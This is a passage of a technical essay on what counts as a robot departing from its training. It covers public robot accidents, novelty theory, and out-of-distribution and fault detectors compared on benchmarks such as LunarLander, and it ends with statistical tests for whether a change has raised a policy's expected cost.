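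Nobody has publicly established why the robot kicked the boy. His parents said that staff were operating it and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. In a subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), Prada reports that unnamed engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", but nothing in the article supports this.

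The possible explanations lead to different verdicts. An operator may have triggered the kick at the wrong moment, in which case the accident is weak evidence about any learned policy. The robot may have played a stored routine as programmed while a child stood in the path of its foot. Or a learned controller may have lost its balance or position and drifted towards the crowd. Only the second explanation, the stored routine, fits the last row of the table, and no good evidence favours it over the others.

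Other accidents have clearer causes, but none is a clean example of departure from training. In November 2025, a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (羊城晚报, 2026) cites local authorities as saying that staff were rehearsing the show and misjudged the safe distance. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊, 2026) cites the museum's statement that the operator had also mishandled the controls. The same article describes a humanoid in Chengdu that did depart from its preset path, in February 2026, and knocked down an elderly spectator.

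The closest match may be a dancing robot in a Shaanxi shopping mall that failed to detect a child, hit the child in the face with its arm, and continued its routine. The source, the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), is a machine-written summary that also attributes the incident to an "AI malfunction", so it is weak evidence about the cause.

No accident of this kind has been confirmed, but one could plausibly happen. Suppose a controller receives only joint angles and readings from a balance sensor. Until the foot touches someone, every number it receives during the kick is the same as in an empty room, so a rarity detector would flag nothing. If the designer's success rule covers only the choreography, the run counts as a success until the contact, and perhaps after it. The sensible remedies are to penalise injuries in the objective and to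 keep people out of reach, and a barrier would have helped in Xinjiang whichever explanation is true.

### Labelling departures from video

Caglar and colleagues tried to connect the competence definition to the rarity definition on real robots. They drove a 12-kilogram four-legged robot (the Unitree A1) and a one-tenth-scale car (HOUND) by remote control over grass, dirt and marshy ground. The robots sometimes slipped, got stuck or tipped over.

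The researchers can't compute the competence set C directly because the controller and the terrain are too complicated. Instead, they watched videos alongside the recorded data and labelled the time steps when the robot did something that took it further from its task. They use these labels as a proxy for the states outside C. To find the same states without labels, they assume that a robot spends most of its time inside C, so states outside it are rare. Their printed formula for this assumption reverses the inequality, which makes competent states the less probable ones, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.

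The intended assumption is stronger than it looks, because it requires every competent state to be at least as common as every incompetent one. It can fail if a wheel stuck in mud stays in nearly the same position for a thousand time steps, since the stuck state then becomes more common than a sharp turn that the robot handles well but makes only once.

All the detectors used only the robot's roll, pitch and yaw, the three angles that describe how its body is turned. One took a moving average of each angle over 300 time steps and raised an alarm if the average was far from its usual value. Another raised an alarm if the moving average was changing fast. The third was an isolation forest, a standard method that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points as outliers if they are isolated after only a few splits. It always flagged 30% of the time steps in a run.

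The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of labelled steps that the detector caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1 on the legged robot | F1 on the wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip at each time step | 0.385 | 0.082 |
| Alarm at every time step (calculated) | about 0.50 | about 0.11 |
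| Moving average | 0.494 | 0.156 |
| Rate of change of the moving average | 0.613 | 0.158 |
| Isolation forest | 0.532 | 0.167 |

Caglar and colleagues compare their detectors with the coin flip and call the best two strong baselines. A permanent alarm, which flags every step, is harder to beat, and its F1 score can be calculated from their results. They also report the Jaccard score, which is the number of steps that are both flagged and labelled, divided by the number that are either. If a share p of the steps is labelled, a coin flip has a Jaccard score of about p/(1 + p), and a permanent alarm has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is twice as much. The coin flip's Jaccard scores were 0.250 and 0.057, so a permanent alarm would have F1 scores of about 0.50 and 0.11. On the legged robot, the isolation forest therefore barely beat a permanent alarm, and the moving average did no better than one.

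By the same arithmetic, p is roughly a third for the legged robot, which is too high for trouble to count as rare, and 6% for the wheeled one. The wheeled robot fits the assumption better, but the isolation forest had to flag 30% of its steps when only about 6% were trouble, so even a perfect ranking would have given an F1 of about 0.33. The forest's score of 0.167 reflects that fixed quota as well as any weakness in the link between rarity and trouble.

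These results support the claim that unusual or fast-changing body angles coincide with trouble more often than chance would produce. They don't test whether departure from training does. The legged robot's default controller plans its movements with a physical model and has no training data in the relevant sense, and the isolation forest compares each moment with the rest of the same run. The researchers also used some knowledge of what failure looks like to design the detectors. They chose body angles because these change rapidly when a robot nearly tips over, and they set the thresholds using labelled runs.

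The low scores don't refute the rarity definition either. Three angles may be too little information, and a detector fitted to proper training data might do much better. But the study relied heavily on its labels, because somebody had to watch the video with the task in mind to find out which rare moments were bad.

### Novelty in the world, the observation and the agent

Another line of research measures novelty and trouble separately, so it doesn't treat everything new as trouble. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) starts from the difference between the state of the world and the agent's observation of it. Something can be new in the world, in the observation or to the agent.

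A world state w′ is a world novelty if it differs by more than a threshold from every world state w in the agent's past experience E:

min over w in E of D_world(w, w′) > δ_world

An observation novelty satisfies the same condition, but with distance measured between observations instead of world states. Both distances depend on the task, so two carrots of slightly different colours can be at distance zero if colour doesn't matter. An agent novelty is an input that the agent fails to recognise or assigns to a special "novel" category.

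A wet carrot that looks dry is new in the world but not in the camera image. Boult and colleagues call this imperceptible novelty, and a program that receives only the image cannot react to it. A glitch in the camera cable produces a strange image of an ordinary scene, which they call faux novelty. If a purple carrot is new in both the world and the image but the agent treats it like any other carrot, it is an ignored novelty. Ignoring it may be right if the carrot still ends up on the plate.

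Whether a novelty matters is a question for a separate quantity, regret. It is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action:

regret = loss(w, a) − loss(w, a*)

Boult and colleagues distinguish regret judged with full knowledge of the world from regret judged on what the agent could observe. When the robot dropped the wet carrot, an all-knowing controller would have gripped harder, so there is regret by the first measure. If even the best controller with the same camera would have dropped it, there is no regret by the second. The second measure is more relevant to whether better training could have helped.

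### Changed gravity in CartPole

They illustrate the theory with CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart has to balance a pole by moving left or right. The world state includes gravity, the length of the pole, the strength of each push and any steady sideways force. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent loses one point if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart runs off the end of its track.

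The agent is a small planner. It simulates one push to the left and one to the right, then chooses whichever leaves the pole closer to upright. Its simulator uses fixed values for gravity and all other parameters. The researchers changed the real values but not the simulator's, which made the agent's predictions wrong. They then measured how well it still balanced the pole.

One way to measure how different two worlds are is to put both in the same observed state, apply the same action and compare what happens next. Changed gravity counts as an observation novelty on this measure, even though the agent never observes gravity, because the pole moves differently than the agent expects. A rarity detector that looked at one state at a time might miss this, because every angle and speed could be ordinary and only the change from one state to the next would be new.

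The agent nevertheless balanced the pole just as well under reasonable changes to gravity or to the pole's length. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the pole leans to the right by an angle φ and is momentarily still. In the next step, gravity adds some rightward angular velocity g. Pushing the cart to the right, under the lean, subtracts b from that velocity, and pushing it to the left adds b. The agent scores each predicted state by its distance from upright, with a weight of 1 on the angle and 0.005 on the angular velocity:

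- push right: |φ + 0.005(g − b)|
- push left: |φ + 0.005(g + b)|

Since φ, g and b are all positive, the first number is always smaller, and the agent pushes right. A wrong value of gravity changes g, and therefore both predictions, but it doesn't change which push is better.

A steady sideways force did reduce performance. If the force pushes the cart to the right, it subtracts h from the pole's angular velocity whichever way the agent pushes. Unlike the pull of gravity, h does not shrink as the pole comes upright, so when φ is small, φ + 0.005(g − h) can be negative. The agent should then push left, but an agent that assumes h = 0 pushes the wrong way. Performance fell as the gap between the real force and the assumed one grew.

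Both changes made the agent's predictions wrong, but only the sideways force changed which action was right. The same distinction may explain some of the results at the sink, where a corn cob and a salt shaker next to the carrot hardly affected the arm. It would be rash to rely on it heavily, though, because the CartPole agent is near-optimal and explicitly compares its two possible actions, while a VLA makes no such comparison. A change that doesn't affect the correct movement can also still ruin a VLA's performance, as moving the camera did.

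Regret can also miss failures that matter for safety. If the sideways force is stronger than the agent's push, the pole will fall whatever the agent does. No action does better than any other, so regret is zero even though the task fails every time. Likewise, an arm that can't lift a carrot frozen to the counter has zero regret. Regret is useful for deciding whether a different policy would help, but the plain cost is a better measure for deciding whether to let the robot continue.

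### What the proposal is still good for

A robot can depart from its training data without misbehaving, as when it places the carrot correctly under a new lamp. It can also misbehave under familiar conditions, as when it drops the carrot. The proposal is therefore false under the distribution and rarity definitions of departure.

Adopting the competence definition, with a success rule that includes the safety of bystanders, could rescue the proposal. Departure and misbehaviour would then nearly coincide, but the proposal would lose its main attraction, because the training record alone would no longer be enough to apply the definition.

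Departure is still useful as a warning. In an invented example, 10% of a robot's runs take place in unfamiliar conditions, and it fails in 40% of those and 10% of the rest. Unfamiliar conditions make failure four times as likely, which is a good reason for care. But out of every 1,000 runs, 40 fail in unfamiliar conditions and 90 in familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would therefore miss 69% of the failures, and 60% of its alarms would be on runs that were going to succeed.

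An engineer can also use departure to identify where the existing evidence no longer applies. If every test used carrots and the robot is now holding a kitchen knife, the measured success rate is a poor guide to how the robot will perform. It may handle the knife well, but nobody has grounds for relying on it. That justifies slower movements or a person standing by, without claiming that the robot has done something wrong. The proposal's main strength is that it works for hazards no one thought to put on a list of forbidden acts.

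Treating every departure from training as a fault can also cause failures. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) discusses planning software for underwater robots that was developed in a simulator, where any change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the situation. In the open sea, the readings vary constantly. A robot running such software can keep reporting discrepancies and replanning until it freezes, drifts off course and loses contact with its operators. The engineers solved this by grouping readings into ranges, so that small differences no longer counted as discrepancies.

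For the robot at the sink, it makes sense to define misbehaviour by the success rule and a list of harms to anyone within the robot's reach, and to treat rarity as one piece of evidence about whether misbehaviour is likely. Definitions based on distribution or cost are better suited to reviewing a month of runs than to stopping a single run. Testing for a suspected wrong goal requires runs in which the intended and suspected goals would lead to different actions. For example, a tester could move the plate to the other side of the sink and see where the robot puts the carrot.

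## Measuring departure from the training data

To use rarity as evidence, an engineer needs a number that rises as the robot's situation becomes less like its training data. Researchers call this number an anomaly score and a program that computes it a detector. Different detectors often give conflicting results because each compares a different aspect of the robot's behaviour with the training data.

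### Five scores and their blind spots

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors, five of which cover the main ideas. In the formulas below, x is a list of numbers describing the robot at one moment, such as joint angles and motor currents, and z is the score.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far x is from the training average μ, allowing for how the readings normally vary together:

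z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and which readings rise and fall together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. Suppose grip force and motor current each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 above average, z is about 4 (ignoring λ). If the force is 2 above average and the current 2 below, z is 80, although each reading is just as far from its average as before.

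This score treats the training data as a single oval cloud. If the arm spends nearly all its time in the training data over either the counter or the plate, its average position is between the two, so an arm stuck halfway gets a normal score.

**Kernel density estimation** places a small bump K, of width h, on each of the n training points and adds up the bumps at x:

p̂(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h), and z = −log(p̂(x) + ε)

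Here d is the number of readings and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the log of zero. The estimate can represent two separate clusters, so it would flag the arm stuck halfway. But it needs a lot of data when there are many readings. Dividing each of eight readings into ten ranges gives 100 million combinations, while thirty runs of 500 steps supply only 15,000 points.

**Reconstruction error** comes from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One network, f, compresses x into fewer numbers, and the other, g, tries to rebuild x from them:

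z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

An autoencoder trained only on normal data should reconstruct unfamiliar data badly. But a flexible enough autoencoder may reconstruct it well anyway, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the data is familiar.

If x describes a single moment, all three scores can miss a worn motor that moves the arm through familiar positions too slowly. The other two scores use a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

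**Ensemble disagreement** is the spread among M such models, each trained on a different resample of the data:

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄‖²

Here ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of model m, and s̄ is the average prediction. If three models predict that the carrot will move 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres, z is about 0.007. If they predict 8, 10 and 12, it is about 2.7. The formula doesn't include the carrot's actual movement, so z can be small even when all the models are wrong, as can happen when a motor wears out in a familiar scene.

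**Prediction error** does use the outcome. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) draws several possible next states from each model in an ensemble and measures the distance from the real next state to the nearest of them:

z = min over m and k of ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

Here k indexes the draws from each model. Taking the minimum allows for chance: if the carrot could roll either left or right, neither outcome should count as a surprise. A high score is still ambiguous, because some normal events, such as contact with an object, are hard to predict. PEDM can also miss an arm that has moved over a part of the counter it never visited in training, if its movements there are still predictable.

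No single score works best on every task. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied ensemble disagreement to the agent's own networks in several simulated tasks. They compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from altered conditions is higher than one from normal conditions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ensemble's best result was 0.993 on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, but only 0.619 on a task with a swinging pendulum. On the pendulum task, a method that needs less computation, switching off random parts of a single network, reached 0.727.

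The experiments included only the altered versions in which the trained agent failed, so the results don't show whether the scores would stay low under a harmless change.

### Changed observations and changed dynamics

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, divide anomalies into two kinds. A sensory anomaly changes the observations that the agent receives but leaves the environment's dynamics alone, as when someone smudges the camera lens. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, which is another name for the transition rule. A worn gripper motor is an example. (This has nothing to do with the "semantic" perturbations in ★-Gen, which change the wording of an instruction.)

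The distinction describes where a fault starts, but a policy that receives wrong readings also chooses wrong actions, which take the robot into unusual states. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, injected four sensor faults and four changes of dynamics into seven simulated tasks. They kept the faults mild enough that the agent didn't fail at once, since a crash is trivial to detect. In a simulated Moon landing, the average reward fell from 213.5 to 124–186 with the sensor faults and to 81–118 with the changed dynamics.

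Danesh and Fern also varied how far ahead their dynamics model predicted. A detector that compares the present with a prediction made 20 steps earlier can't reflect the full effect of a fault until at least 20 steps after it begins. The delay can be worthwhile when a sensor drifts slowly, because the drift barely shows from one step to the next. Averaged over all eight kinds of fault, predicting 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead worked about equally well.

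### Why correlated errors escape

Most earlier tests added random noise that was independent at every step. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that real faults often persist, since a smudge on a lens distorts every image in a similar way. They model persistent noise with an autoregressive process:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Yₜ is the error at step t, εₜ is fresh random noise, and φ sets how much of the last error carries over. The errors are independent when φ = 0, but when φ = 0.95 an error to the left is usually followed by many more.

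A score based on the size of one error at a time is the same whether the errors in the gripper's measured position are +1, −1, +1, −1 mm or +1, +1, +1, +1 mm. The first sequence averages to zero, but the second keeps pushing the gripper to the same side.

In their simplest test, the true state never changed and the observation was pure noise. At a random point in each run, the noise became correlated but kept the same magnitude. PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50 on two versions of this test, which is chance. This is because a model trained on independent noise learns that the last reading doesn't help predict the next, so it always predicts the average. Its error therefore depends only on the size of the noise, which the correlation doesn't change.

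Their own detector, DEXTER, analyses the last ten steps together. It computes hundreds of statistics about each reading over that window, then rates how unusual they are using isolation forests, the outlier-finding method from the off-road robot study. It scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the same two versions. When the correlated noise affected the observations in three control tasks, PEDM averaged only 0.59, and DEXTER did better in 17 of 18 settings.

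In CartPole, PEDM did better than DEXTER on severe changes that were not correlated in this way, such as a strong sideways force, scoring between 0.90 and 1.0 while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. DEXTER was usually ahead on minor versions of the same changes. It makes sense to run both kinds of detector, as Nasvytis and colleagues suggest.

A detector may not need hundreds of statistics to summarise a window of readings. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only two for each reading: its average over the window and the similarity of its latest value to the earlier ones. They report that their detector was about five percentage points more accurate than strong existing detectors, with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation.

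### The cumulative-sum rule

A detector also needs a rule for turning scores into alarms. Raising an alarm whenever one score is high enough wastes the evidence in a series of slightly high scores. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds that evidence up:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the latest residual (or any other score), ν is its average in normal operation, and k is a slack that lets small excesses pass. The rule raises an alarm when g crosses a threshold. Suppose ν = 1, k = 0.5, the threshold is 2.5, and g starts at zero:

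| Step | Residual | Residual − 1 − 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The sum can't go below zero, so it stays at 0 after the first step. It crosses the threshold at the fourth step, whereas a rule that waited for a single residual above 3 would not have raised an alarm. A lone residual of 3.5 would raise the sum from 0 to only 2.0, and each normal reading of 1 afterwards would lower it by 0.5. The running sum therefore detects sustained changes well but brief ones poorly.

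Nasvytis and colleagues used a version without slack and set its threshold on held-out normal runs, so that about 1% of such runs would raise a false alarm. With this rule, DEXTER took an average of 20 and 28 steps to detect the correlated noise in the two versions of the simplest test. PEDM with the same rule recorded 200 steps in both versions, meaning it never raised an alarm, because its scores didn't respond to the noise and adding them up couldn't help.

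### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues tested their eight detectors in LunarLander, a simulated task in which a small craft must land safely. The state consists of eight numbers that give the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, and whether each leg is touching the ground. At each step, the policy either does nothing or fires the left, main or right engine. It had been trained with reinforcement learning to land well, and its average reward was about 230.

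The researchers fitted every detector to 30 normal runs. They then collected 20 runs for each of nine faults, with each fault starting at step 166 of a possible 500. They created the five observation faults by editing recordings of normal runs. They created the four actuator or dynamics faults by changing the simulation during flight, so the policy's responses affected what happened next.

Mittag and colleagues compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a normal run that started identically. They did this because scores can also rise during a normal run, for instance as the lander nears the ground, so a detector can seem to detect a fault only because the fault occurs late.

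The matched comparison removed most of the apparent success of one detector, Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories separate. Comparing early and late scores within each run gave an AUROC of 0.901, but the matched comparison gave 0.539. Even on runs with no fault, the detector distinguished the second part of the run from the first with an AUROC of 0.812.

The results below are averages over the nine faults. The false-positive column gives the share of normal steps that a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the steps after a fault. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector's actual alarm, out of a maximum of 334.

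| Detector | AUROC | False positives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

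The time-series detector computes averages, slopes and similar statistics over a moving window, much as DEXTER does. PEDM has the best AUROC but the longest delay. The delay is long because the researchers set PEDM's alarm threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data, and scores after a fault, though usually higher than normal ones, often stayed below that maximum. An engineer who chose a detector by AUROC alone could therefore choose one that ranks faults well but rarely raises an alarm in time.

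The averages don't show the large differences between faults. For each fault, the next table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and its other results.

| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | False positives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
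| Broken correlation | Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Delayed observations | Readings up to ten steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | An earlier engine action repeats | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
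| Action-dependent dynamics | Movements too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Gradual drift | Movements become too large over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

Delayed observations are hard to detect because every delayed reading is a real reading from the same flight, so a density estimate scores it as normal. The only sign of the delay is a mismatch between the movement and the action recorded with it, which is slight when the lander is moving smoothly. The researchers added the delay to finished recordings, so the policy never acted on an old reading. On a real robot, the policy would act on old readings, and the resulting clumsy movements might make the fault easier to detect.

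The action-dependent fault alters movements only when the main engine fires, but the benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as anomalous. This probably limits any detector's score. If the main engine fired on 30% of steps (an invented figure), and a detector spotted all of those but couldn't tell the rest from normal steps, its AUROC would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, close to PEDM's actual 0.636. The calculation ignores the effect of altered movements on later steps, but it suggests that the low score partly reflects the labelling. The delay is a more serious problem, because PEDM raised no alarms in any of the 20 runs.

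The stuck actuator case shows that a detector can notice a fault without identifying it. Kernel density had no information about the engine, but it did best because the lander soon drifted into unusual states. PEDM was at a disadvantage because it received the action the policy ordered rather than the one the engine carried out.

The size of a fault also affects how well PEDM detects it. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when Mittag and colleagues made every movement 15% too large, and 0.927 when they made movements 2.2 times their proper size.

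All of these numbers come from one policy in one simple environment, with eight readings and no camera, whereas a household robot receives millions of pixels. The labels also record whether the researchers injected a fault, not whether the lander crashed, so a detector is scored as correct for flagging a change that the policy handles easily.

### Six environments and a simpler detector

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested fifteen detectors in six environments, including simulated walking robots and a small video game, with ten separately trained policies in each. When the researchers left out the matched comparison, eight detectors appeared to find faults in runs that had none.

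Their new detector combined a model that predicts the next state with a backward model that predicts the previous one. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. That figure covers only four kinds of fault, so it isn't comparable with PEDM's 0.874 over nine. The backward model added no clear benefit, and the researchers recommend leaving it out.

The simpler version starts from iₜ, the negative log-probability that a dynamics model gives to the observed next state. It compares iₜ with its usual value at that step:

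zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / max(σ(t), ε)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and standard deviation of i at step t across normal runs, and ε prevents division by zero. The final score is the average of z over the last 20 steps.

In tests of the full detector, the averaging raised AUROC by 0.040, the comparison with normal runs by 0.009, and the use of actions by 0.010. As with the cumulative sum, much of the benefit came from combining evidence over time. Comparing step t with the same step in normal runs is harder for a household robot. Its fiftieth step could be part of wiping a table or lifting a pan, so there may be no usual value to compare with.

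### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

A more basic objection is that none of these scores measures where an input came from. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument, mainly about image classifiers, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Many detectors use a classifier's features (the internal numbers it computes from an image) or its confidence in a label. Li and colleagues argue that having unusual features or a low-confidence label is not the same as coming from another distribution, and that no adjustment to the scoring formula can remove the difference.

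A classifier learns features that help it separate the classes in its training data, and training does not push it to learn others. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

They also measured how much of the problem a better formula could fix. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which gave it information that no real detector has, but it still couldn't fully separate the two groups in the harder tests. Even with features from the largest model they tried, trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 0.95 because the two groups' features were too similar.

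Confidence is an unreliable measure of departure for a different reason. A classifier may be unsure how to label a photograph of a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse, even though the photograph is typical of its training data. It can also be confident about a foreign image that happens to have strong features of a familiar class. Across 14 models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of foreign ones on average.

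The argument also applies to ensembles. Disagreement among an ensemble's models measures uncertainty due to limited data, which shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited data from familiar classes, the models would agree on every image, including foreign ones, so their disagreement could not be used to detect foreign images.

The case against density estimates is more surprising, because the probability of x under the training distribution seems to be exactly the right quantity. By Bayes' rule, however, the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio

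p(x | foreign) / p(x | training)

and a density estimate supplies only the bottom half. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The numbers −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a perfect density model gives them the same score. But 2 is about seven times as likely under the foreign distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely.

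The perfect density model has an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.92, but that rule requires knowing which side the foreign inputs are on, and nobody can learn this from the training data.

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should at least try to estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution than the training data. One way is to train the detector on examples of such inputs as an extra class. They found that this works only when the examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later, and they acknowledge that in settings such as driving, each surprise tends to be different. The same is true in a kitchen. Their argument about what the scores fail to measure is convincing, but they don't offer a practical replacement for a robot in an open-ended environment.

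It also applies unevenly to the detectors on the lunar lander. They worked directly on the lander's readings or movements, not on features learned for classifying images, so they were less likely to discard the relevant information. The argument about densities still applies to them. A wet carrot slipping from the gripper may be very improbable under the dynamics model even though it belongs to the training distribution, where it happens once in 200 times.

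### The model's confusion matters more than the input's origin

Guérin and colleagues argue that a robot's monitor is there to stop errors from spreading through the system. This is the best reply to Li and colleagues, because a monitor can usually do that without identifying where an input came from. A classifier's uncertainty between a cat and a dog is useful even if the photograph is from a familiar source. On this view, low confidence is a poor way to tell where an input came from but a reasonable way to tell whether the robot is likely to make an error, which is what its owner would want to know.

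Researchers should therefore judge monitors by the errors they catch. Guérin and colleagues found that ranking monitors by how well they recognise unfamiliar data doesn't identify the ones that are best at catching errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which methods tuned to recognise unfamiliar data did less well at detecting failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that what a benchmark of unfamiliar data measures depends partly on how researchers construct the unfamiliar examples.

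Guérin and colleagues also improved monitors by removing from the monitors' training data any example that the classifier had misclassified. A monitor trained on those examples learns to accept inputs that resemble them.

A model's confidence is a limited measure of departure from the training data, because models can be confidently wrong. When a classifier that was not trained on dogs labels a dog as a cat with high confidence, that confidence doesn't show that the input is unlike the training data or that the label is wrong.

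Agents that act can have the same problem. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, tested whether a policy's indecision reveals unfamiliar states in CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. They measured indecision by the entropy of the policy's action probabilities:

H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero when the policy always chooses the same action in state s, and highest when all actions are equally likely. The researchers trained each policy on four levels and then ran it on new ones. They expected training to make the policy decisive only in familiar states. But entropy separated old levels from new ones better after a single training update (AUROC 0.71 to 0.78) than at the end of training (0.52 to 0.76), probably because the trained policies had become decisive on new levels too. Some of those decisions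 may have been good, but the researchers didn't check.

Measuring both unfamiliarity and confidence is therefore sensible. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a system that does both for recordings of brain activity. One part checks whether a recording is unfamiliar. The other uses familiar data to convert the classifier's confidence into an estimated probability that its prediction is right, and rejects any prediction below 60%. The first part guards against confident mistakes on unfamiliar recordings, while the second is more useful on familiar ones. Both parts can still miss a confident mistake on a familiar recording.

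Dario and colleagues propose a similar division for aircraft, with a further monitor for the declared operating conditions. A warning from each monitor calls for a different response. If the arm at the sink is working in an unfamiliar kitchen, the developer should run new tests there. If its movements no longer match its dynamics model, a technician should check the motors and sensors. If the policy is unsure what to do, the arm may need to slow down or ask for help. Researchers have built scores to help detect when large robot policies need to do so. A high score on any of these measures is a reason to look more closely, but none of them measures whether the robot drops more carrots than it used to.

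## Testing whether a change is harmful

Counting drops is the most direct way to find out whether a robot drops more carrots than it used to. A test based only on those counts won't flag a new lamp or an unfamiliar vegetable unless the robot does worse. It applies the cost definition of departure, under which use departs from training when the expected cost of a run has risen. A few failures in a row may be bad luck, so the test also needs a rule for how many failures indicate a real increase.

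Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) supplied such a rule for robots in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They train a policy so that its expected cost under training conditions has a guaranteed upper limit. If the cost of the robot's later runs is clearly above that limit, something harmful has probably changed. They call this OOD detection, but they count a set of environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training.

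### A guaranteed limit on expected cost

Each run has a cost between 0 and 1. A run's environment is everything outside the robot that varies between runs, such as the object on the table or the wind. Ĵ is the policy's average cost over its m training environments. It usually underestimates the true expected cost, J_train, because training selected the policy for doing well in those same environments.

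To correct for this, Farid and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that limits how far a learned model's true cost can exceed its cost on the training data. Before looking at the training environments, the engineer chooses a probability distribution over policies, P₀. Training turns this into another distribution, P, that favours policies with low cost. A computer then draws one policy from P, and the robot uses it from then on. With probability at least 1 − δ,

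J_train ≤ Ĵ + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m

D₂ is the Rényi divergence, which grows as training moves P further from P₀. Training minimises the whole right-hand side instead of Ĵ alone, so D₂ acts as a penalty for fitting the training environments too closely. More environments make the limit tighter. With δ = 0.01 and D₂ = 0, √R is 0.14 for 500 environments and 0.033 for 10,000. Subtracting √R from Ĵ instead of adding it gives a lower limit on J_train.

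### Two tests and three verdicts

Let C be the average cost of n new runs, U the upper limit and L the lower one. The first test supposes that the new conditions are no worse than the training conditions. If so, and if U is valid, the probability of an average cost as high as C is at most

exp(−2n(C − U)²), when C is above U.

The test comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. If the result is below a threshold such as 0.05, the test classifies the shift as harmful.

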